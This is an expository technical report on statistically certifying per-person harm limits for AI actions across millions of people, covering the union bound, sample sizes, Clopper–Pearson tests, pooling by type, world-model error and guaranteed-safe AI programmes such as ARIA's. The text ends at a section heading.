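# Certifying harm limits for millions of people at once: the union bound, sample sizes and error rates

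## What a per-person harm limit is and what certifying one means

A per-person harm limit is a cap on the probability that a single action by an AI system harms any one individual. For example, the limit might be one in a million for each person the action affects. Certifying the limit means producing evidence that others can check, showing that the action stays within it. This is a short statistical exercise for one person but becomes harder for millions, because a check with a 1% chance of error per person can still be wrong about many people.

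An AI system that balances an electricity grid might propose to reroute power across a region of ten million people. Nearly everyone would notice nothing, but a badly timed outage could be fatal for the few people who run ventilators at home. An average risk of one in a million across the region could mean that ten people are certain to die and the other 9,999,990 face no risk. A cap on each person's risk rules this out, which is the main reason to write limits person by person despite the trouble.

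### Guaranteed-safe AI

In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a general framework for checking AI systems against numerical limits. They object that testing and red-teaming (having people try to provoke bad behaviour) find some failures but don't bound the probability of the ones nobody found. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of release. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, which they build from three parts.

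The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. Examples are an epidemic simulator and a program that predicts how a power grid responds to a switching order. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is the procedure that checks the system, or one proposed action, against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit. The certificate holds only relative to the world model. If the model leaves out ventilators, the certificate gives no assurance to the people who depend on them, however careful the checking. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

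Harm also needs a definition. In an appendix, they take one from work on causal models, in which an event is harmful if it causes an outcome worse than some default level and an alternative to that event would have led to a better outcome. They call this a starting point and expect it to be hard to apply in a complex model. Once harm is defined, a specification can be a list of inequalities on probabilities, all of which must hold. Ten million per-person limits form such a list, with one inequality for each person.

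Statistics comes in with the verifier, which Dalrymple and colleagues rank from 0 to 10 by the strength of its guarantee. Level 0 gives no numbers. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests, from improvised trials to automated tools that inspect the system's internals while searching for inputs on which it fails. A level 6 method would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but it gives little assurance when stopped after a finite time. Level 7 combines that method with the automated search. Level 8 adds a formula for how much the method has left uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound bound, meaning a number that the true probability of failure never exceeds, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues judge that strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

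A verifier that simulates an action many times and counts the harm fits level 8 best, but only loosely, because a formula for how often sampling will give a wrong answer is not quite a measure of coverage. The paper's formal definition allows this kind of verifier, since a verifier may take random numbers as an input. Sampling cannot reach level 9, because an unlucky sample can produce a bound below the true value. That remaining chance of error causes the difficulty with large populations. A verifier with a proof for each person would have no sampling error to divide among them.

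### Where the proposal stands

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, runs a programme to build tools for this approach. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists a budget of £59 million. An early version of the programme's thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), planned the work around a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI system's actions and let it operate only within agreed limits. A successful demonstration was meant to produce a scientific consensus that the approach was workable, along with international cooperation to pursue it.

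The programme no longer has that aim. In *Safeguarded AI* (version 2.0 of the thesis, May 2026), Ammann judges that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and turns the programme towards making society more resilient. The change began earlier. In a 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that successive frontier models had exceeded his expectations, so many of the capabilities the programme had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building mathematical tools, put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, and dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems. The programme ends in late 2027.

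Ammann still gives, as an example specification, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. However, proving that software is correct rarely involves a list of people and their separate risks. Work on grids and supply chains would involve such a list, but it now comes later in the programme's plans. None of these documents contains a worked-out scheme for certifying a separate limit for each of millions of people. The statistical methods for such a scheme are mostly old and come from other fields.

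### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Every certificate of this kind involves two small numbers. The harm limit, ε (epsilon), is the highest probability of harm from one action that the specification allows for a single person. The certificate error, δ (delta), is the highest allowed probability that the verifier issues a false certificate because of sampling luck. The running example, the grid action, has a population of N = 10,000,000 people, with ε = 0.000001 and δ = 0.01.

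ε concerns chance in the world. Consider a woman on a home ventilator. Given the action and the world model, she has some true probability p of coming to harm, and the specification requires p to be at most ε. δ concerns chance in the verifier's sampling: the verifier cannot see p directly, only a finite number of simulations, and those may happen to look better than the truth. More computing drives δ down and leaves her risk exactly where it was. A gentler action lowers her risk and does nothing for δ.

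If she were over the limit, a test at δ = 1% would fail at least 99 times in 100. Passing the test does not mean that she is within the limit with probability 99%, because calculating that probability also requires knowing how common dangerous actions were to begin with.

The two numbers have counterparts in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024). They derive an upper bound on the probability that an action does harm, and the bound holds only with probability at least 1 − δ. A guardrail rejects the action if the bound exceeds a threshold C, which corresponds to ε here. But their δ allows for observed data that point towards the wrong theory of the world, whereas the δ of a simulating verifier allows only for an unlucky batch of simulations from a model it takes as given. Anyone who wants protection against both has to count both error probabilities.

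Bengio and colleagues also warn that risk accumulates across actions when a harm limit applies to only one action at a time. If an agent takes 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%. Risk accumulates more slowly at a limit of one in a million, but a thousand grid actions, each exactly at the limit for the same woman, still expose her to about a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm.

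The meanings of δ and ε vary between papers. In *Bounding the Black Box* by Levy and Perl (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems under laws such as the EU's AI Act, δ is the acceptable failure rate and ε is the range of inputs under test, so a reader who carries this report's notation across will misread it. Their procedure still keeps the two questions separate. A public authority first fixes the acceptable failure rate, and the developer then takes samples to put an upper bound on the true one. Levy and Perl insist that the acceptable rate is a value judgement that engineering cannot supply. That seems right, and it applies to the limit of one in a million in the running example, which is a stipulation rather than a finding.

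### Testing one person

A simulated run is one random draw of what happens in the world model after the action, including the weather, the demand for power and which transformer fails. To compare acting with doing nothing, a sample specification in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) evaluates the same draw of the unknowns twice, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing. It counts harm to a person only if the harm occurs in the first case and not in the second. Each run therefore gives a yes-or-no answer to whether the action harms the woman on the ventilator.

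The simplest test is the zero-harm rule: certify her only if no simulated run harmed her. The question is how many runs that takes. Suppose her true probability p is above ε. One run leaves her unharmed with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all leave her unharmed with probability (1 − p)^n, which is smaller than (1 − ε)^n. So the rule wrongly certifies her with probability at most δ as long as

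(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms and using the fact that −ln(1 − ε) is very nearly ε when ε is small (and never less than ε, so the approximation errs on the safe side) gives

n ≈ ln(1/δ) / ε.

In the running example ln(100) is about 4.6, and n comes to 4.6 million runs.

The length of the test depends much more on the harm limit than on the certificate error. Making the limit ten times stricter makes the test ten times longer, or 46 million runs. Making the certificate error a hundred times smaller, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the original length, to 9.2 million runs.

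Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The formula gives a confidence level for this claim. If each mile is an independent trial, a car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million would complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time, so the confidence is about 63%. Reaching 99% would take 4.6 million miles without a failure.

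Levy and Perl propose Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample's average can stray from the true average, and they mention certifying a failure rate of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The inequality is close to useless for limits this small because it doesn't take into account how little rare events vary from sample to sample. Certifying that rate with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 2.3 quintillion samples (2.3 × 10^18) even with no failures, compared with 4.6 billion using the argument above.

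### When some runs show harm

The zero-harm rule can reject people who are in fact safe. If the woman's true risk is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, there is about a 37% chance that at least one of 4.6 million runs will harm her, and the verifier will then refuse to certify her. One harmful run in several million is weak evidence that her risk exceeds the limit, so a verifier needs a way to account for it without discarding the whole test.

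The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Suppose k of the n runs harm her. The upper end of the interval is the value of p at which the probability of k or fewer harmful runs is exactly δ. Any larger p would make that result less likely than δ, so the verifier rules those values out. The verifier certifies her if the upper end is at or below ε. This is the one-sided version. The two-sided interval splits the error between an upper and a lower end, but a safety check needs only the upper end. When k = 0, the condition becomes (1 − p)^n = δ, which gives the zero-harm rule.

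Each harmful run raises the number of runs needed for a pass, by less than one might fear:

| Harmful runs | Total runs needed (ε = one in a million, δ = 1%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 million |
| 1 | 6.6 million |
| 2 | 8.4 million |
| 3 | 10.0 million |
| 10 | 20.1 million |

The verifier has to choose the number of runs from the table before starting. Stopping at 4.6 million runs if none has been harmful, but continuing to 6.6 million if one has, gives a dangerous action two chances to pass. For a person whose risk is almost exactly at the limit, this raises the probability of a wrong pass from 1% to about 1.6%, and each further extension raises it more.

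A dishonest developer could do much worse by repeating the whole test with fresh random numbers until it passes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing wrongly, a hundred attempts give at least one false pass about 63% of the time. Dalrymple describes a certificate that consists of a complete record of a randomised computation. An auditor checks that the record is valid and that its random numbers match a public source the developer does not control. This would stop the developer from rerunning the test until it passes, if the developer must also commit to the draw in advance.

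### From one person to many

If we run the same test on all ten million people, only people over the limit can be wrongly certified, whatever the sample looks like. In the worst case, everyone is slightly over the limit, and a test with a 1% chance of error for each person would wrongly certify 100,000 people on average.

The standard fix uses the union bound, which is the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities.

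1. Let X be the number of the events A₁, …, A_N that happen. The indicator of "at least one happens" (1 if so, 0 if not) is never larger than X, so P(at least one) ≤ E[X], the average of X.
2. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so E[X] = P(A₁) + … + P(A_N).

Both lines hold whether or not the events are independent. This is a major advantage here because people on the same street lose power in the same simulated runs.

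Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are all over the limit, and each one's test wrongly passes with probability 1%. By the union bound, the probability of wrongly certifying at least one of them is at most 3%. Suppose also that the verifier picks one of 100 equally likely random seeds, and that each test wrongly passes on exactly one of them. If these are three different seeds, the verifier wrongly certifies somebody on 3 seeds out of 100, so the probability is exactly 3%. If all three tests wrongly pass on the same seed, the probability is 1%, and the bound overstates it threefold. If the tests are independent, which requires more than 100 seeds, the probability is 1 − 0.99³, or about 2.97%. The bound holds however the errors overlap, so the verifier can keep the total to at most 1% by running each test at an error rate of a third of 1%.

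With N people the same recipe gives each of them an error allowance of δ/N. In the running example that is 0.01 divided by ten million, or one in a billion. Whether a verifier needs to be this strict depends on what the certificate is supposed to promise, and there are at least three candidates:

- A simultaneous guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no person on the verifier's list of certified people is over the limit, and it costs a few times as many runs as a test of one person.
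- An all-or-nothing certificate is a single verdict that everyone is within the limit, which the verifier issues only if every person's test passes, and it can do without the division altogether.
- A nobody-harmed guarantee is a bound on the probability that the action harms anyone at all, which is a far stricter demand on the action itself.

A limit on each person's risk is weaker than a promise that nobody will come to harm, though the two are easy to confuse. ARIA's sample specification is closer to the promise. It requires a probability below one in ten thousand that anyone comes to harm who would not have done so had the AI done nothing. Moving "anyone" outside the probability, so that the bound applies to each person separately, would turn the specification into a set of per-person limits. In the running example, an action could satisfy all of those limits with an expected ten people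 harmed.

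## Certifying ten million individual limits by simulating one action

To give the simultaneous guarantee for the grid action, a verifier tests each of the ten million people with an error allowance of δ/N, or one in a billion. Each test is ten million times stricter than the 1% test for one person, but the verifier needs only about 4.5 times as many simulated runs.

### From 4.6 million runs to 20.7 million

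Someone over the limit passes the zero-harm rule with probability less than (1 − ε)^n. Requiring this to be at most δ/N, and taking logarithms as in the one-person case, gives

n ≈ ln(N/δ) / ε.

In the running example, N/δ is a hundred times ten million, or one billion. Its natural logarithm is 20.7, so the test takes 20.7 million runs, compared with 4.6 million for one person.

The population appears only inside the logarithm because the chance of passing by luck shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. For someone exactly at the limit, every further 2.3 million runs divides the chance of being unharmed in all of them by ten. That chance is 1 in 100 after 4.6 million runs, 1 in 1,000 after 6.9 million and 1 in a billion after 20.7 million. A population ten times larger therefore requires another 2.3 million runs, whatever its original size.

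| People covered | Error allowance per person | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 4.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.5 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a billion | 20.7 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 27.4 million |

Extending the guarantee from one region to everyone alive adds about a third to the number of runs.

By the union bound, the chance that the verifier certifies anyone who is over the limit is at most 1%, even if all ten million people are. If only a thousand were, the chance would be at most one in a million. The verifier doesn't know how many people are over the limit, so it plans for the case where all ten million are.

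Control engineers have used the same calculation with controller designs in place of people. In *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) considered a finite list of possible designs, all tested on one shared set of random conditions. They proved that the chance of any bad design passing is at most the number of designs times the chance of a single bad design passing. The number of samples needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the length of the list, and they point out that very long lists remain practical.

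Running 4.5 times as many trials is easy when each takes a few seconds of computing, but it can be impractical when each uses up something scarce. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the zero-harm arithmetic to prompts that test a language model. If the model's true harm rate is one in a thousand, bringing the chance of a clean result below 1% takes more than 4,603 prompts, and the largest test suite reviewed there has 2,100. Reducing that chance to one in a billion would take about 20,700.

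Medical datasets can be too small to certify even one policy. In *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, Li and Yu (2026) tested policies that turn an image classifier's output into recommended actions. They wanted evidence that fewer than 1% of severe cases would get a harmful recommendation. They had 366 severe COVID-19 cases, but certifying one policy would have required at least 459 without a single error, and correcting for their whole family of candidate policies raised that to 1,233.

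### One run serves everybody

Each simulated run computes the action's effects on everyone in the region, so it provides one trial each for Ana, Ben and everyone else. After 20.7 million runs, the verifier has 20.7 million trials for each person. Under the zero-harm rule, it only needs to store whether any run harmed that person, which takes one bit per person, or 1.25 megabytes for ten million people.

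The union bound still holds when the storm that cuts off Ana also cuts off Ben next door, because it allows for any overlap between the errors in their tests. Ana's test only requires her own trials to be independent from one run to the next, which they are if every run starts from fresh random numbers.

The simulation runs must be independent of each other. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the usual numbers of failure-free trials needed to bound a failure rate, such as 299 for a rate below 1% at 95% confidence. It requires that the trials be independent and come from the system's real operating conditions. A simulator that reused its random seeds, or began each run where the last one ended, would violate the independence requirement for every person on the list.

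Dependence between people can make the test stricter than it needs to be. Suppose all ten million are slightly over the limit and every run harms either all of them or none. They then pass or fail together, so the chance of any wrong certificate is one in a billion, even though the verifier was willing to accept 1%. A test of 4.6 million runs would have been enough, so the other 16.1 million were unnecessary. Not knowing how people's harms depend on each other can't add more runs than that here.

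At the opposite extreme, knowing that people's results are independent would save almost nothing. The Šidák correction, an exact alternative to the union bound for independent tests, sets each person's error probability so that the chance of no error at all is exactly 99%. This raises the allowed error probability per person from 1 in a billion to about 1.005 in a billion, which saves roughly 5,000 of the 20.7 million runs.

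In *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) simulate many control strategies, for instance for a satellite, and score each one on several goals, such as usefulness and battery life. The Šidák correction would apply across strategies, because each gets separate runs, but not across the scores of a single strategy, which all come from the same runs. They use the union bound throughout, because the Šidák correction is only slightly more efficient and is harder to work with when the error allowance is divided unequally.

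### The cost in computing

Suppose a run takes one microsecond of processor time per person. Simulating the region once then takes ten seconds, and 20.7 million runs take 207 million seconds, or about 6.6 processor-years. Since the runs don't depend on each other, ten thousand processors could finish in under six hours.

Giving each person a separate set of runs would take 207 trillion runs. The power that reaches one house depends on demand and equipment across the network, so a run for Ana alone would still have to simulate the region. Separate runs would therefore take ten million times as much computing as shared ones, about 66 million processor-years. They would take no more computing than shared runs if the simulator could work out each person's outcome without anyone else's, but that isn't possible for grids, epidemics or supply chains.

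The one-microsecond figure is a guess, and probably optimistic. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) reports sample counts and times for a prototype tool, SVHyper, that work out to roughly four to nine microseconds per sample, even on test systems as simple as a password check. At that speed per person, the shared test would take between 26 and 59 processor-years, which is still within reach of a large computing centre. Methods that make harm common in the simulation and then correct for it can cut the number of runs much further.

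Ahmadian and Torfah's paper is also a recent example of dividing an error allowance. A hyperproperty is a property that compares several executions of a system, such as whether a chip's power consumption reveals its secret key. To check one statistically, the tool takes an outer sample of executions and, for each of these, makes an inner estimate by sampling more executions to compare with it. They reserve half of the error allowance for the outer sample and use the union bound to divide the other half equally among the inner estimates. *Feasibility Determination for Subjective Probability Constraints* (2026) uses the same equal split when checking several limits on probabilities by simulation.

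Sometimes N isn't known beforehand, because the tool keeps sampling until its estimate settles. An equal split is then impossible, so the j-th inner estimate gets a share of 6/(π²j²). The first gets 61%, the second 15% and the tenth 0.6%, and the shares add up to exactly one even if the sampling never stops. Stopping early wastes the shares set aside for later estimates.

In one of their results, SVHyper estimates how often an attacker's best single guess would match a user's password. When the number of possible passwords grows from ten thousand to a trillion, the number of samples rises only from 17 million to 37 million, and the estimates stay within 0.003 of the true values. The number of samples grows slowly because the tool samples some guesses, fits a curve to the most successful ones and extrapolates to the best, so it never examines most of the trillion. This differs from the logarithmic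 growth that comes from the union bound. Extrapolating is a reasonable way to estimate a maximum, but it would not guarantee a limit for each person on a list. The tolerance of 0.02 is also 20,000 times as large as a harm limit of one in a million.

### Safe people who fail the test

The zero-harm rule rejects some safe people even when it tests one person at a time. A longer test rejects more of them, because each additional run is another chance for a rare harm to occur.

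A man whose risk is one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, can expect about two harmful runs in 20.7 million. The chance of none is e^(−2.07), or 12.6%, so he fails about 87% of the time, compared with 37% in the one-person test. If everyone in the region were as safe as he is, the verifier would refuse to certify about 8.7 million of them. To pass with 99% probability, a person would need a risk of about one in two billion, roughly two thousand times below the limit. The guarantee would still be true, since it covers only the people on the list, but a list that left out most of the region's safe people would be of little use.

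The remedy, as for one person, is to allow some harmful runs and lengthen the test to compensate. When harm is rare and the runs are independent, the number of harmful runs for a person very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare events, with mean np. The verifier needs a number of runs n and a cut-off c that satisfy two conditions:

1. Someone at the limit, with mean nε, has c or fewer harmful runs with probability at most one in a billion.
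2. Someone at a tenth of the limit, with mean nε/10, rarely has more than c.

How rarely depends on whether the aim is for each safe person to pass with 99% probability, or for all of them to pass together with 99% probability. Solving the two conditions numerically gives these tests:

| Test | Harmful runs allowed | Total runs | Outcome for people at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 4.6 million | passes 63% of the time |
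| One person | 4 | 11.6 million | passes 99% of the time |
| Ten million people | 0 | 20.7 million | each passes 13% of the time |
| Ten million people | 10 | 43.6 million | each passes 99.5% of the time |
| Ten million people | 29 | 75.2 million | all pass together 99.5% of the time |

In the last test, someone at the limit has about 75 harmful runs on average, and the chance of 29 or fewer is one in a billion. Someone at a tenth of the limit has 7.5 on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in two billion. The union bound therefore limits both the chance that any dangerous case gets through and the chance that any of ten million safe people is turned away. The test takes about 6.5 times the 11.6 million runs needed for one person, or about 24 processor-years at the speed assumed above.

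I expect most verifiers would prefer the test with ten harmful runs. If everybody were at a tenth of the limit, it would wrongly refuse about 54,000 people. For them, the verifier could look for a gentler action or plan a second test with its own share of the error allowance. Avoiding these refusals would take another 32 million runs.

Alamo and colleagues give a formula that avoids the numerical work. If m is the number of harmful runs allowed and L = ln(N/δ), it is enough to take

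n = (m + L + √(2mL)) / ε.

With m = 29 this gives 84.4 million runs, about 12% more than the exact answer. With m = 0 it reduces to the zero-harm formula.

These tests rarely pass people whose risk is just under the limit. Even someone whose risk is half the limit would have about 38 harmful runs on average in the longest test and would fail it about 91% of the time. Distinguishing half the limit from the limit with a one-in-a-billion chance of error takes many more runs. A verifier willing to accept a small share of wrong names on the list could use a looser test, as genome researchers do.

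### Choosing among several actions

The calculation assumes that the action was chosen before the simulations began. An AI system that manages a grid is more likely to simulate a thousand switching plans and recommend whichever looks safest. That plan may look safest only because its simulations happened to show little harm, and the correction for ten million people doesn't account for choosing among a thousand plans.

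The direct solution is to treat every pair of a person and a plan as a separate test. With M plans there are NM pairs, and the number of runs per plan becomes

n ≈ ln(NM/δ) / ε.

For a thousand plans this is 27.6 million runs, and for a million plans 34.5 million. The guarantee then holds for whichever plan the system picks, for whatever reason. Li and Yu do the same with their medical policies, dividing the error allowance by the number of policies times the number of tests on each. The list of candidates has to be final before anyone looks at the results. Li and Yu point out that adding candidates after some have failed would need a new argument.

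The logarithm also appears in older work on choosing between simulated strategies. In *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), estimating one strategy's success rate to within 0.01, with 99% confidence, takes about 26,500 simulations. Doing the same for a million strategies, with 99% confidence that all the estimates hold at once, takes about 95,600 simulations each, 3.6 times as many. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) has a similar rule for AI agents that must choose how to recover from a failure. The rule either certifies one best action or gives no answer. The number of actions enters through a logarithm, and the rule allows the outcomes of different actions within the same simulated branch to depend on each other.

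However, the logarithm limits only the growth in runs per plan, and every plan needs its own simulation. The union bound lets the verifier test all the plans on the same storms, but the verifier still has to work out what each plan does in each storm. A thousand plans take about 8,800 processor-years, compared with 6.6 for one plan. The correction raises the computing time per plan by only about a third, and the rest of the increase comes from simulating a thousand plans.

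Choosing strategies first and certifying them afterwards takes far fewer simulations. In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) use a small part of their simulations to compare strategies roughly, then discard the weak ones and use the remaining simulations on the better ones. By their formula, this can cut the number of simulations more than 1,500-fold at the accuracy in the 2013 example. In the later paper, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues also evaluate the surviving strategies on new runs after the search, so that lucky results in the search can't bias the guarantee.

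For the grid, the first comparison might use 10,000 runs per plan, far too few to test anyone's individual limit. But if the average risk is one in ten million, each run harms about one person in the region, so 10,000 runs produce about 10,000 harms, enough to compare the plans' totals. The verifier would then test only the plan with the lowest total, using 20.7 million fresh runs. This final test is needed because a plan with a low total might still put nearly all of its risk on one person. The whole procedure would take under ten processor-years.

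If the winner fails, the system can test the runner-up, and then perhaps a third plan. Alamo and colleagues give the k-th candidate a fresh set of runs and 6/(π²k²) of the error allowance, the same shrinking share that SVHyper uses. Under the zero-harm rule, the first candidate would need 21.2 million runs and the tenth 25.8 million. They also warn that if every candidate has some small risk, a rule allowing no failures may never accept any of them, even when the risk is within the limit. Each rejection makes the next test longer and therefore harder for a safe candidate to pass. Their scheme lets the number of permitted failures grow with the number of attempts.

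### Grouping people by type

Many of the ten million are alike in the ways relevant to the grid: they live in similar houses on similar streets and have no medical equipment. Suppose the verifier sorts everyone into 1,000 types of 10,000 people and tests one limit per type. The error allowance per test becomes one in 100,000, which alone reduces the requirement to 11.5 million trials. Each run also now supplies 10,000 trials of each type, which reduces the number of runs much further. About 1,150 runs would be enough, some 18,000 times fewer than before, and one processor could finish them in a little over three hours.

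This calculation needs two assumptions that the person-by-person test did without.

One assumption is that harms to people of the same type are independent within a run. If a failed substation harms either all 10,000 of them or none, each run counts as only one trial, and the test again needs 11.5 million runs. Dependence between people is not a problem when each has a separate test, but it matters a great deal when the verifier counts neighbours as repeated trials of one another. A cautious verifier could count each run as one trial, however many people it includes, but this would give up most of the saving from pooling.

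The other assumption is that people of the same type have the same risk. Suppose the woman on the home ventilator has a risk of one in a thousand and is grouped with 9,999 people who face no danger. The average risk for the type is then one in ten million, a tenth of the limit, although her own risk is a thousand times the limit. In 1,150 runs, there is about a 32% chance that nothing happens to her and the type passes with a clean record. The certificate would then badly understate her risk, even though it was correct about the average. In the individual test, she would be harmed in about 20,700 of the 20.7 million runs, so the verifier could not miss it.

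Li and Yu found a milder version of this problem in a set of skin images. The severe cases, 302 melanomas and 42 squamous-cell carcinomas, together supported a claim that the rate of harmful recommendations was below 5%. None of the 42 carcinomas had received a harmful recommendation, but with so few cases the upper bound on their error rate was still 21.6%. Li and Yu therefore certified the overall claim and withheld the one about carcinomas. A verifier that pools people by type should also be prepared to withhold claims about small or unusual groups.

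Pooling is safest when the world model describes every member of a type with identical inputs, including their place in the network. They then have the same risk in the model, so the verifier loses nothing by treating them as one. But the inputs may be identical only because the records are incomplete. If the records omit the woman's ventilator, testing her separately would not help her either.

### When the world model is wrong

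The error rate of one in a billion per person covers only sampling error and assumes that the world model is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) examines how far such small numbers can be trusted as estimates of very unlikely catastrophes. In its example, a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The probability of disaster is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

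Ord and colleagues divide the ways to be mistaken into three. The theory may be inadequate, the model built from it may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a slip. For the grid, these could be a poor understanding of how power cuts injure people, a missing list of ventilators and a bug in the simulator. One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of any such mistake. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and studies of hospital drug charts that suggest dose errors in 1–2% of cases, even with lives at stake. Software for simulating a region of ten million people has many more places where a mistake could go unnoticed than a drug chart does.

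If the grid's world model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong in a way that matters, the bound on the chance that an individual is over the limit and certified anyway rises from one in a billion to about one in a thousand. Further runs can't lower this bound. Another 6.9 million would reduce the sampling error to one in a trillion but wouldn't change the chance that the model is wrong.

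The guarantee for the list as a whole weakens much less. A wrong model is a single event that affects everybody, so the verifier counts it once, not ten million times. The upper bound on the chance that the list contains any wrong name rises from 1% to 1.1%. The one-in-a-billion figure was chosen only to keep that total at 1%, and nobody should quote it to a member of the public as the reliability of their own certificate.

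Doubt about the model can also put a person's risk over the harm limit. Suppose the limit is one in a million, and a person's risk is exactly that if the model is right but one in a thousand if it is wrong. If the model has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the person's overall risk is about two in a million, twice the limit, even if the verifier makes no sampling error.

Part of this can go into the simulation. In their definition of guaranteed-safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues allow a probability distribution over several world models and ask that the models err on the side of overstating harmful effects where feasible. Each run could then begin by drawing one model at random, so that the harm count includes doubt about which is right. The count would still leave out any mistake that all the models share.

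Ord and colleagues suggest adding a second, independent argument for the same conclusion. If another team built its own grid model, also with a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and the verifier certified only people who passed under both models, the chance of both being wrong would be one in a million. This holds only if the two teams' mistakes are unrelated. If both teams took their lists of home ventilators from the same incomplete register, their models would miss the same people.

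## Promising that nobody will be harmed

Even if everyone on the certified list belongs there, the grid action can still harm ten people on average. A regulator might therefore ask for the nobody-harmed guarantee, which could require at most a 1% chance that the action harms anyone.

One way to get it is to apply the union bound to the harms themselves, as well as to the verifier's mistakes. The chance that the action harms someone is at most the sum of ten million individual chances, so it stays within 1% if each person's risk is at most 0.01/N, or one in a billion. The verifier then has to divide both the harm limit and the certificate error by N, and the zero-harm rule takes

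n ≈ N × ln(N/δ) / 0.01

runs. In the running example that is 20.7 billion harm-free runs, a thousand times as many as the list needed. The population now also appears outside the logarithm, so doubling it slightly more than doubles the work. At ten seconds per run for the whole region, the test would take about 6,600 processor-years.

### Testing for any harm at all

Each simulated run covers the whole region, so the verifier can use much less computation by checking only whether the action harmed anybody in each run. Harm to at least one person is a single event with a single probability, so the one-person test applies unchanged. With a 1% limit on that probability and a certificate error of 1%, the zero-harm rule takes 459 runs, which one processor could do in 77 minutes.

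The long test needs about 45 million times as many runs. Dividing the harm limit accounts for a factor of ten million, and dividing the certificate error accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5. The extra runs let the long test show that each person's risk is below one in a billion, which the short test does not show. Suppose the woman on the home ventilator has a 0.5% chance of dying, which is 5,000 times the individual limit, and nobody else is at risk. The chance that the action harms someone is then 0.5%, so the nobody-harmed guarantee is true, and the action passes all 459 runs about one time in ten.

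So the promise to the region doesn't imply the promise to her, and a verifier who cares about both has to check both. This takes almost no extra work. During the 20.7 million runs that test the individual limits, the verifier can also count those in which anyone was harmed, and give the regional test a small share of the error allowance.

The usual problem of rejecting safe actions is also mild here. An action with a 0.1% chance of harming anybody passes the 459-run test 63% of the time. With a test of about 1,160 runs that allows up to four harmful ones, the pass rate rises to 99%.

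### From one in a million to certainty

How the individual risks relate to the joint one depends on how the harms overlap. Write p₁, …, p_N for each person's probability of harm. Then

max pᵢ ≤ P(anyone harmed) ≤ p₁ + … + p_N.

The left side holds because harm to any one person means somebody is harmed, so the probability that somebody is harmed is at least that of harm to the person most at risk. The right side is the union bound, which is uninformative once the sum exceeds one.

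If each person's risk is one in a million, the risks sum to 10, so the probability that someone is harmed could be anything from one in a million to 1. If the only danger is a single disaster that harms the whole region at once, that probability is the same as Ana's own risk. If instead the region is divided into a million groups of ten and every run harms exactly one group, chosen at random, each person's risk is still one in a million, but someone is harmed in every run.

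| How the harms overlap | Everyone at one in a million | Everyone at one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| All together or not at all | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
| Independent | 99.995% | 0.995% |
| No more overlap than necessary | certain | 1% |

The right-hand column shows that the divided limit wastes almost nothing when harms are independent. It is far too strict when they coincide.

The left-hand column implies that guaranteeing nobody will be harmed favours rare disasters over frequent small accidents with the same total toll, a preference few regulators would choose explicitly. If each person's risk is one in a million, an action harms ten people on average, however much the harms overlap. If the chance of any harm is 1%, each harmful run must therefore harm 1,000 people on average. An action that spreads the same harm over separate small accidents fails the nobody-harmed test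 almost immediately.

Knowing something about the overlap can tighten the upper bound. *Efficient Relaxations for Joint Chance Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2016), which sets voltage limits across a power network, corrects the plain sum for counting overlapping failures several times. Where the overlap is too hard to compute, it uses the smallest overlap that the individual probabilities allow. It notes that this correction is likely to be zero when there are many constraints or the probabilities are small. For ten million people the correction is certainly zero, because the individual risks would have to add up to more than 9,999,999 to force everybody's harms to coincide.

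### When there is no single simulation

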